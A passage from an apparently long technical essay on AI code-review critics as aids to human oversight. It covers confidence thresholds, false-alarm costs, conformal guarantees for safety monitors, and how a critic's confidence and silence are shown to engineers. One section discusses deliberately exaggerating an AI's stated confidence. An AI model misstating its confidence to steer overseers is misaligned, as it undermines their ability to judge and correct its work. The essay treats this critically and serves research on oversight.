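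Arbiters should know what information the critic had. Google's AI didn't use earlier mammograms, but the arbiters could. Earlier images were available in 75% of the cases where they overruled the AI and the woman had cancer, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. When reviewers in the Scottish study rejected a flag, 54% of the time it was because the spot hadn't changed since the last mammogram. A code critic that sees only the edited lines may object to something that another file already handles, and an arbiter who knows what the critic saw can check the other files first. But history can be falsely reassuring, because code that has run for years without trouble may fail when a new change calls it differently.

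The first reviewer's reasons would also help the arbiter, who can't tell from an approval alone whether the reviewer considered the disputed line. If the reviewer noted that they tested an empty input and got the right result, the arbiter can check whether the critic's objection concerns that case or another one. The reviewer should write the note before seeing the objection, because a note written afterwards may become a defence of the approval.

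Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should also display the type of abnormality and its confidence in each marked area. For code, the critic would show the kind of fault and how often its past objections of that kind proved right at the same stage of review. If arbiters see only changes that a person has already approved, a record from all code changes would mislead them.

Sossavi's results favour telling arbiters that an objection came from an AI, since disclosure increased corrections and didn't noticeably increase wrongful dismissals. But the evidence on wrongful dismissals is weak, because there were only 13 of them and four second readers. Software teams can check whether an arbiter was right to dismiss an objection by running a test, which takes only time. Screening programmes can't easily do the same, because a biopsy for every dismissed flag would harm healthy women.

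## Setting the level of confidence at which the critic objects

Checking an objection to code takes only time, but a critic that objects too often can take up more time than it saves. A team therefore has to decide how likely an error must be before the critic mentions it. Trębacz and colleagues offered a rule for this in December 2025, when they described the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rule values an objection at

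P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost.

The saving is what the team gains when a correct objection stops an error. The checking time is the time the overseer spends on an objection, whether it is right or wrong. The false-alarm damage is any further harm from a wrong objection, such as a needless edit to a line that worked.

### From costs to a threshold

An objection is worth making when this value is above zero, which happens when

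P(correct) > (checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving + false-alarm cost).

Suppose stopping an error saves 100 minutes, checking an objection takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The critic should then object whenever the probability of an error is above 15/105, or about 14%, which includes some cases where there is probably no error.

This calculation assumes that the overseer acts on every correct objection. If engineers check every objection but dismiss half of the correct ones, the expected saving falls to 50 minutes and the threshold rises to 15/55, or about 27%. If they ignore half of all objections without opening them, the expected saving and the expected time spent on both correct and mistaken objections fall by half, so the threshold stays at 14%. A team therefore needs to know how often its engineers pass over correct objections and whether they checked them first.

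The rule also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly adds some correct objections and some false alarms, and the slope of the curve is the ratio between the two rates of increase. With a base rate of b, the critic should stop lowering its threshold where

slope = (1 − b)/b × (checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving − checking cost).

With the example's costs, that slope is about 3.2 at a base rate of 5% and 16.5 at 1%. The table applies these costs to the curve assumed earlier for the example's critic. The "weakest objection" is one that only just passes the threshold.

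| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Chance that the weakest objection is right (5% base rate) | Hours saved per 1,000 changes (5% base rate) | Hours saved per 1,000 changes (1% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 44% | 29 | 4 |
| 5% | 68% | 15% | 39 | −2 |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 36 | −13 |
| 20% | 90% | 3% | 20 | −36 |

At a base rate of 5%, the best of these settings is the one with 5% false alarms. The running critic's original setting, with 10% false alarms, is worse because its weakest objections have only an 8% chance of being right, and checking an objection saves time only if that chance is above 14%. The setting's overall precision is 30%, but that is an average that includes stronger objections. At a base rate of 1%, the original setting wastes 13 hours.

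The rule fails if the critic's stated confidence is wrong near the threshold. If the critic assigns 20% confidence to objections that are right 5% of the time, each one should save 6 minutes under the rule but actually loses almost 10. If it assigns 10% to objections that are right 40% of the time, it withholds objections that would each save 27 minutes. Assigning 90% instead of 60% does no harm here, because the critic should object either way. The overall calibration error can therefore be small even when errors near the threshold waste time.

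A change in the base rate can do the same damage if nobody corrects the stated confidence for it. A team with enough labelled results can avoid relying on the stated numbers by trying every cut-off and keeping the one that saves the most time. It has to repeat this whenever the base rate or the time lost to each kind of mistake changes.

### OpenAI's case for fewer objections

Trębacz and colleagues set the Codex reviewer to favour precision over sensitivity. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, so a reviewer that finds slightly fewer bugs but keeps its users' trust will prevent more of them. They adjust the balance through instructions, which range from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting as many findings as possible. Precision falls as sensitivity rises, and CriticGPT's developers had controlled the same trade-off with an adjustable search.

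A better reviewer can find more problems and also raise fewer false alarms. When GPT-5 was given only the edited lines, it made many important comments but also many false ones. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training it for code review helped further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. But in a talk on the same work, Trębacz said that even these engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when they didn't maintain the code.

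OpenAI wants the opposite balance in the automated checkers it uses to train code-writing models. These checkers should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are somewhat oversensitive. The cost rule explains much of the difference, since the example's threshold falls from 14% to 5/105, or about 5%, when no human time is spent. A training checker can also have extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use must guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs, partly because a model trained with an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code.

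In deployment, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code from its own model. But the comparison includes only errors the reviewer mentioned, and the main worry about a model reviewing its own code is that it will miss the same errors it missed when writing it.

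They also tested how much computing the reviewer needs. They collected issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different budgets. Even with a small fraction of the computing that went into writing the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. More computing mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms, so a team that cuts the budget should recheck its threshold. As the budget shrank, sensitivity fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test contains only known issues, so it can't show whether a longer run finds new ones.

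The share of comments that authors act on is a weak measure of precision. An author may change a harmless line because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct comment because the fault is trivial. Several times, Trębacz has dismissed a comment on her own code and found after an hour's work that it was right.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of 54,713 AI comments in 341 public Python projects, found that developers often accept comments without marking them as resolved. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and said it was incorrect in 67. Developers marked 73% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. Codex's lower rate doesn't show that it was the least accurate. Among its resolved comments, 89% concerned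 functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which more often suggested changes that are easy to accept, such as edits to documentation.

The choice of measure can greatly affect the results. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by another reviewer, CodeRabbit, that had drawn feedback from developers, and found that developers accepted 36% and rejected 56%. Counting edits to the disputed line isn't a reliable alternative, because developers may edit it for unrelated reasons (*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 2026).

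An edit may also leave the error in place. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the programmer blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. In simulated edit histories of small programs, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The rate in real projects may be very different.

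### When silence is expensive

One argument for having the critic object at lower confidence is that an overseer may read less carefully after a clean review. The cost rule leaves this out because it gives silence a value of zero. Trębacz reports that some people have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to deploy. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

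The saving in the rule should therefore count only errors that engineers would otherwise miss. If they would catch 60% of errors without an objection, a correct objection saves 40 minutes on average instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 33%. If they become careless when the critic raises no objection and catch only 20%, the saving is 80 minutes and the threshold falls to 18%. The critic should therefore object at lower confidence when people rely more on its silence.

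People can also dismiss false alarms, as Taib's readers often did, but they can't respond to an objection the critic never makes. And some errors are so harmful that even a small chance of one deserves attention. If an error would waste 10,000 minutes, about four weeks of one person's work, the threshold is 0.15%. Taken literally, this threshold means the critic should post an objection that has a 1 in 667 chance of being right.

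Few engineers would keep checking such objections carefully. The cost rule values each objection separately and does not account for how a false alarm affects the way people treat the next one.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists have studied this effect with alarms in cockpits and control rooms. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing when it stays silent. Compliance should depend on how often there is a problem when the alarm sounds, and reliance on how often there is no problem when it is silent. In the "cry-wolf" effect, people who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. This is hard to avoid when the problem is rare, because most alarms will then be false even if the system is very accurate, as Raja Parasuraman and colleagues pointed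 out in 1997.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews two early experiments on how an alarm's reliability affects people's responses. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were right, but slowly when only 25% were. In the other, by Bliss and colleagues, most people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were right. Only about 10% responded more rationally, by answering every alarm when 75% were right or none when 25% were.

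Matching of this kind would favour a stricter critic. Suppose engineers open a random share of objections equal to the critic's precision. At a base rate of 5%, the setting with 5% false alarms then saves about 16 hours instead of 39, because engineers open only 42% of its objections. The setting with 1% false alarms saves 20 hours instead of 29 and becomes the best of the four. Weak objections now make engineers less likely to open the strong ones, an effect the original rule left out.

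But code reviewers can usually check an objection, and being able to check affects how people respond to false alarms. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people who monitored a process while doing other tasks. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were right. When people couldn't check the alarms and at most half were right, most participants left many unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could check an alarm against the underlying data, even though checking took time from another task. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but adding another task did affect how people responded. An engineer who can easily test objections may therefore put up with many false ones, at least when the workload is manageable.

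False alarms can do harm even when people check them. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that made 32 errors in 80 trials, all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

| Alarm | Ability to detect failures (d') | Average response time |
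|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Only misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Only false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

The alarm that gave false alarms was worse than no alarm. Participants went along with 35% of its false alarms and responded slowly even when it was right. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses did less damage, since participants knew about them and overlooked only 5% of the failures that the alarm missed.

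This supports OpenAI's preference for precision, but the experiment was extreme. The alarm prone to false alarms went off in 72 of the 80 trials, and only half of the 80 had failures, so it gave people very little information. The other alarm missed 80% of failures, which kept its users alert. A critic that misses only 20% of errors may not have that effect. Checking the gauge when the first alarm was silent was wasted effort, because that alarm never missed a failure, but an engineer who keeps reading code after a critic raises no objections might find an error it missed.

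### What decides between the two cases

The two positions mostly disagree about the numbers that go into the rule. The table changes one of the example's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Original example | 14% |
| A failing test reduces checking to 1 minute | 6% |
| Checking takes an hour, as it did for Trębacz | 62% |
| The error would cost 20 minutes | 60% |
| The error would cost 1,000 minutes | 1.5% |

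An error is never worth mentioning if it does less harm than the time lost checking it, even if the critic is certain. This is why Trębacz and colleagues say that a correct comment about style can have negative value.

When the threshold for objecting is stated as a probability, it doesn't depend on the base rate of errors. The base rate does affect how strong the critic's evidence must be to reach that threshold, so the same critic should object less often on a team that makes fewer errors.

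The severity of the possible flaw and the effort of checking an objection affect the threshold much more than the harm from a false alarm does, and a team can reduce the checking effort. A critic that supplies a failing test with each objection can object at a lower level of confidence. The most uncertain input is how overseers respond over time. The alarm experiments used students in short sessions, so a team would have to test whether its own engineers start ignoring objections, for example by trying two thresholds on similar projects.

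### Separate thresholds and a limit per item

Because errors differ in severity, using one confidence threshold for all of them wastes time on trivial faults or suppresses serious ones. The Codex reviewer already filters by severity. On GitHub, it posts only issues in the top two categories, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's documentation. Teams can change which issues belong in those categories, for example by telling it to treat typos in documentation as P1, and can give stricter instructions for particular packages.

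Under the cost rule, the critic should weigh severity together with confidence. With the figures used above, objecting when there is a 5% chance of an error that would waste 1,000 minutes saves about 35 minutes on average. Objecting when there is a 90% chance of an error that would waste 20 minutes saves less than 8. A filter on confidence alone would keep the second objection and drop the first.

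A weakness of separate thresholds is that the critic usually assigns the severity itself. If it labels ordinary bugs as critical, they all qualify for the lowest threshold. A team therefore has to check severity labels against what people later conclude, just as it checks confidence. It also needs examples of severe errors to set the threshold for them, and severe errors are the rarest.

Limiting the number of objections to each change directly controls the overseer's workload. If checking an objection takes 10 minutes, a limit of five means the overseer spends at most 50 minutes checking objections to any one change. The critic should keep the objections with the highest expected saving, which aren't always the ones it is surest about. A limit can't replace a threshold, because the critic could still post five weak objections to a sound change. The limit would also hide three of the errors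 in a change with eight, though the critic could at least report how many objections it held back.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that produced 1% false alarms on a test set may produce more in use, partly because the test set was a limited sample. Conformal methods allow for this. The team collects the critic's scores on n sound items that it hasn't used to build or adjust the critic. The critic then objects to a new item only if

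(1 + number of sound items scoring at least as high) / (n + 1) ≤ target false-alarm rate.

With 199 sound code changes and a target false-objection rate of 5%, the critic objects to a new change if at most 9 of the 199 score as high. If the new change is also sound and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top 10. This holds for any critic, however badly calibrated its scores are.

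In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on detecting phishing and spam in 39,935 emails. They set a target false-alarm rate of 1% and compared the method with an ordinary threshold chosen on separate validation data.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary | Sensitivity, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Sensitivity, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
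| BERT, trained on the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The language models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so there were few places to put a threshold. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference, because neither could separate emails with the same score. The conformal method met the target, but with so few scores available, its threshold for GPT-4o was much stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness gave 105 distinct scores and raised sensitivity to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. Some of the conformal method's advantage may come from its careful treatment of tied scores, since Bista and colleagues note that the right ordinary threshold could match it.

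The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With 199 sound changes and a 5% target, about one team in ten would end up with a real false-alarm rate above 7%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of guarantee with a stricter one that limits the chance of a team's real rate exceeding the target. To be 95% sure of staying under 5%, a team with 199 sound changes could allow only about 4 of them above the threshold instead of 9. In the paper's experiments, the stricter version caught fewer unsafe or incorrect outputs. Neither version makes the critic better at telling errors from sound changes, so the guarantee can hold while the critic misses most errors.

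The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that new sound items resemble the calibration items so closely that their order carries no information. A new kind of sound item can violate this assumption, but a lower base rate doesn't, because the calculation uses only sound items. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate ones from another collection, false alarms rose to 2.1%, twice the target. A critic calibrated on one programming language could likewise raise too many false alarms on another.

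Setting the threshold is harder for code because nobody can be certain that a change is sound. If 5% of the supposedly sound changes contain unnoticed errors, the critic will give many of them high scores, and the threshold will rise to exclude them. For the critic in the running example, with a 1% target, sensitivity would fall from 42% to about 18%. The guarantee would still hold, but the critic would make fewer than half as many correct objections.

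Teams that worry more about missed errors can limit those instead, using a sample of known errors to set the critic's threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) applied this approach to software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. With a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's area on average, the software missed 9.87% across 1,000 random splits of the data. For a critic, the sample must resemble the errors in the work it will review, and planted errors may be too easy to detect.

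A guarantee about precision would be closer to what an overseer experiences, but it is harder to obtain. Raising the threshold never increases false alarms, but it can lower precision if it removes more correct objections than false ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to measures that can rise or fall as the threshold rises. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each category of extracted fact, choosing the lowest one that keeps the share of wrong facts in a calibration sample within the target. Its formula has no margin for sampling error, so the paper's claim of a guarantee on new data is too strong. A precision guarantee would also stop holding if the base rate changed.

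Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use an update that a critic could apply after each item:

new threshold = old threshold + step size × (loss − target).

The loss could be 1 if the critic raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target of 2% and a step size of 0.01, each false alarm would raise the threshold by 0.0098, and every other item would lower it by 0.0002. The long-run rate of false alarms then settles at or below the target even if the work changes, provided that a high enough threshold prevents them. The method doesn't need exchangeability, but it does need a correct verdict on every objection. Each correct objection that overseers wrongly dismiss counts as a false alarm and raises the threshold, so the critic objects less often.

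## Showing the critic's confidence to the overseer

The threshold determines whether the engineer sees an objection. The engineer then needs to know how likely the objection is to be right. A well-calibrated percentage is accurate on average, but it can be hard for engineers to combine with their own opinion of the code.

### When calibration isn't enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a rational person with perfectly calibrated advice may be unable to reach the best decisions. "Rational" here means that the person's decisions are monotone, so an engineer who would reject a change given their own level of suspicion and the critic's would also reject it if either were higher.

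Suppose an engineer glances at 300 code changes and is worried or unworried about each. The critic then gives each change a 20% or 60% chance of containing an error. Passing a flawed change is as bad as rejecting a sound one, so the engineer should reject a change when the chance of an error is above 50%.

| | Critic gives 20% | Critic gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer unworried | 5 of 100 flawed (5%) | 40 of 50 flawed (80%) |
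| Engineer worried | 35 of 100 flawed (35%) | 20 of 50 flawed (40%) |

The critic is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 200 changes it rates at 20% are flawed, as are 60 of the 100 it rates at 60%. The engineer's worry is also informative, because 37% of the changes that worry them are flawed, compared with 30% of the others. The best rule is to reject only the 50 changes in the top right cell, which makes 70 mistakes. But it requires the engineer to reject changes that look fine to them and pass changes that worry them, even though the critic rates both at 60%. The best monotone rule is to reject everything rated at 60%, which makes 80 mistakes and ignores the engineer's opinion.

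This could happen if the engineer and the critic both treat messy code as more likely to be faulty. When the critic gives a 60% chance of a fault in code that looks fine to the engineer, it has probably found a specific fault. When the code is messy, the mess may be the only reason for the 60%.

The critic's confidence is aligned with the engineer's if greater suspicion never goes with a lower chance of an error. In symbols, for any two levels of the engineer's suspicion with h ≤ h′ and of the critic's confidence with b ≤ b′,

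P(error | h, b) ≤ P(error | h′, b′).

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule, which here is 80% − 40%, or 0.40. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that smaller violations allow a monotone rule to come closer to the best rule.

Ordinary recalibration can't help, because the critic's 20% and 60% are already right on average. The proposed remedy is multicalibration, using the overseer's confidence to define the groups. The engineer records an opinion first, and the system then corrects the critic's number separately for each opinion. An unworried engineer would see 5% or 80%, and a worried one would see 35% or 40%. Rejecting everything above 50% now gives the best result, 70 mistakes.

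This takes a lot of data. With four levels of human confidence and five of the critic's, a team has to estimate 20 shares, which would take 2,000 checked changes at 100 per share. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the AI's stated confidence, so the corrections may also go out of date.

There is some evidence that the higher an AI's confidence in an answer, the further people move towards it, whatever they thought before. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found this pattern when they reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four simple tasks. People with AI help beat the AI alone on only one task, recognising American cities, which also had the best alignment. With only four tasks, though, something else about that task could explain the result.

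### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), the same researchers had 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They said how confident they were, saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red, and could then change their guess.

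The researchers varied alignment mainly by choosing which cards players saw. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI. For a fourth group, the researchers chose cards the same way as for the worst-aligned group, but multicalibrated the AI's estimates using data from 302 of the 703 recruits.

| Cards shown | AI's estimate | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed towards the AI's estimate | Calibrated | 0.20 |
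| Skewed away from it | Calibrated | 0.10 |
| Not skewed | Calibrated | 0.06 |
| Skewed towards the original estimate | Multicalibrated | 0.12 |

Players whose first guess was not the best one for the pile switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups with the original AI. Multicalibration improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong.

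The 15-point difference probably overstates what a team could gain by changing the display. In the worst-aligned group, the skewed cards tended to point players towards the AI's estimate, so the AI contradicted their wrong guesses less often. A team can't choose what its engineers notice in the code, but it can change the critic's numbers, which is what the multicalibrated group tested. The researchers suggest that more calibration data or finer groups might produce a larger gain.

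The 2023 proof doesn't explain the 15 points either. The best monotone rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group, so the players in the worst-aligned group could have used the information better.

One possible reason is that good rules are harder to learn when confidence is misaligned. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures this difficulty by regret, or how much worse a learner does over time than someone who knew the best rule from the start. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of human confidence levels, B is the number of AI confidence levels and T is the number of decisions. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps regret to about √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B.

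In the card game, players had four levels of confidence after grouping, and the calibrated AI had 13. Without alignment, a learner has to work out the best choice for each of the 52 combinations, but with alignment it needs only four thresholds, one for each level of its own confidence.

The researchers replayed data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to learning algorithms. The algorithms that looked for thresholds learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on a task about predicting people's income, where the chance of a high income didn't rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The learners were algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show that people would learn faster too. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, but engineers rarely do, especially about changes they approved.

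### The case for exaggerated confidence

Showing people a number that is deliberately wrong can also improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first studied how people use advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. People tended to underuse it. On the paintings, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing advice that was right 90% of the time. (The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants.)

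The researchers then fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find a better way to display confidence:

shown log-odds = α × original log-odds + β, for the answer the AI favours.

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 51% becomes 74%, and 70% becomes 86%. The AI's answer stays the same. In a new experiment with 50 people per task, exaggerating the AI's confidence improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. On two tasks repeated with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

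Exaggeration helped because the advice was better than the recipients' own judgment, and the gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. The researchers didn't test experts. In the running example, 70% of the critic's objections are false, so inflating its confidence could lead engineers to make more overcalls.

One objection to exaggeration is that it misleads people and will stop working once they notice. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants identified cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

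In the first experiment, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. The AI improved the whole group's accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 points for people with the calibrated AI. Unlike in Vodrahalli's experiments, exaggeration therefore did harm even though most people hadn't noticed it. The results may differ because Li's AI was wrong more often, so people had more bad advice to follow.

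In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. Now 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its correct ones, so their results were no better overall. If overseers discover that a team has exaggerated its critic's confidence, they could start rejecting the critic's good objections too.

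Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They also didn't study how people adapt over time.

One possible defence of showing a miscalibrated number is that people can learn from it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was about 94% accurate and then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original, underconfident probabilities, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated, with calibration error (the reliability part of the Brier score) falling from 0.063 to 0.041. People in that group became more cautious in general but did not learn which cells to be cautious about.

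The paper addresses the honesty problem by keeping the calibrated number available and telling people about any altered signal. The experiment didn't test whether people still learn from an altered number when they know it has been altered, and Li's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. Multicalibration avoids the problem because its numbers match the actual flaw rates. In the earlier example, when an unworried engineer sees 80%, such changes really are flawed 80% of the time.

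### Numbers, words, lists and evidence

People read the same confidence number in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. A critic should therefore say what its number means, such as "a 70% chance that this is a real error".

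The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each. The answer came with a percentage, a verbal label ("high" or "low" confidence), source icons, another design or no indicator. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, but the differences between designs were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Showing high confidence raised accuracy ratings from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and the increase was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. The experiment measured people's impressions rather than their decisions, so it can't show which display helps people catch errors.

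Verbal hedges such as "this might be a bug" have a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people accept less of an AI's advice without making them more accurate. A percentage is easier to compare with past results. The same paper cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of the AI's advice more than its stated confidence did. This is a reason to show the critic's past accuracy beside its confidence.

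Showing confidence in more detail doesn't necessarily help the overseer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the uncertain words. The highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and the step-by-step scores made them check elsewhere less. No display reliably improved accuracy. Each level of detail had its own visual design, which may account for some of the differences.

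A ranked list shows the engineer which objections to check first, without giving percentages. It requires discrimination but not calibration, so the badly calibrated critic B from the opening section would produce a perfect list. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which showing uncertainty as a ranking helped people use a model more appropriately. But the engineer can't tell from a ranking when to stop checking, because the top objection to a change may have a 90% chance of being right or a 5% chance. The critic should therefore give the probability as well.

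The critic could also show its reasons without a number. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's level of certainty affected people's confidence, but explanations of its verdict or uncertainty didn't.

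The court assistant described earlier was more useful because it highlighted passages that law students could check for themselves.

### Presenting silence

In the running example, about 1.2% of the changes that the critic leaves without comment contain a serious error. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the formula for this remaining risk is

remaining risk = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

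A green tick or the words "no issues found" would hide this risk. One of the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. An engineer could easily read a tick the same way. A better message would be:

> The critic raised no objection. About 12 in 1,000 changes that it leaves without comment contain a serious error, compared with 50 in 1,000 before review. It read the edited files but did not run the program or examine the database scripts.

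The last sentence shows the engineer where to look. The comparison with 50 in 1,000 makes clear that the review has reduced the risk without removing it. These experiments didn't test messages about silence, so a team should check that its engineers understand this one and still read the code.

Even a 1.2% chance of an error can be too high. If the error would waste 10,000 minutes of work, the expected loss is about two hours, so a careful reading is probably worthwhile. If it would waste 100 minutes, the expected loss is just over one minute.

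The 1.2% is also an average over changes with very different risks. At the running critic's threshold, the weakest objection has about an 8% chance of being right, so a change that scores just below it has nearly an 8% chance of containing an error. If the critic produces calibrated scores, it should show the remaining risk for each change, or at least mark those close to the threshold.

The team has to estimate the remaining risk by checking a random sample of the changes that drew no objection. If it checks 100 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the message should say "probably fewer than 3 in 100".

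### A sample objection

Suppose a change to an online shop's billing code makes the program divide by the order total, which is zero when a gift card pays for everything. A bad objection might read:

> This is a critical issue. The discount logic in this file is fragile and could cause serious billing failures. I have carefully verified this and am highly confident. I recommend refactoring the logic to make it more robust.

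The engineer can't tell which line is wrong or what would make it fail. The claim to have verified the problem also discourages checking without offering any evidence. A good objection would read:

> Location: billing/discount.py, line 48, in the function apply_discount.
>
> Claim: Checkout crashes when a customer uses a discount code and a gift card covers the whole order.
>
> Evidence: Line 48 divides by the order total. Line 31 sets the total to zero for these orders, and nothing in between prevents the division.
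>
> Check: The attached test, gift_card_zero, takes about a minute to run. The critic could not run it because it has no access to the test payment service.
>
> Confidence: 70% that this crash can happen. The main doubt is whether checkout skips this function when there is nothing left to pay.
>
> Record: Engineers checked 60 of this critic's earlier division-by-zero objections to code that nobody had yet reviewed and found that 41 were right (68%).

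If this objection is wrong, the engineer can quickly dismiss it by running the test or finding the code that skips the function. The critic's record also helps them judge the stated confidence. If the critic had given 95% for a kind of objection that is right 68% of the time, the engineer would have reason to doubt the number unless the evidence was unusually strong. The record is specific to unreviewed code because, as explained earlier, the critic's objections to approved changes are right less often.

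## Checking what the critic does to oversight in real use

A reader study ends before the critic goes into real use. Once it does, the work changes, overseers get used to the critic, and there is no answer key. Computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, is a well-documented case of a critic that did well in tests and worse in use.

### Promising tests, weaker practice

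*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites an estimate from 2000 that the software could have prevented 77% of radiologists' misses. It also cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the number of cancers found rose 19.5% and call-backs rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

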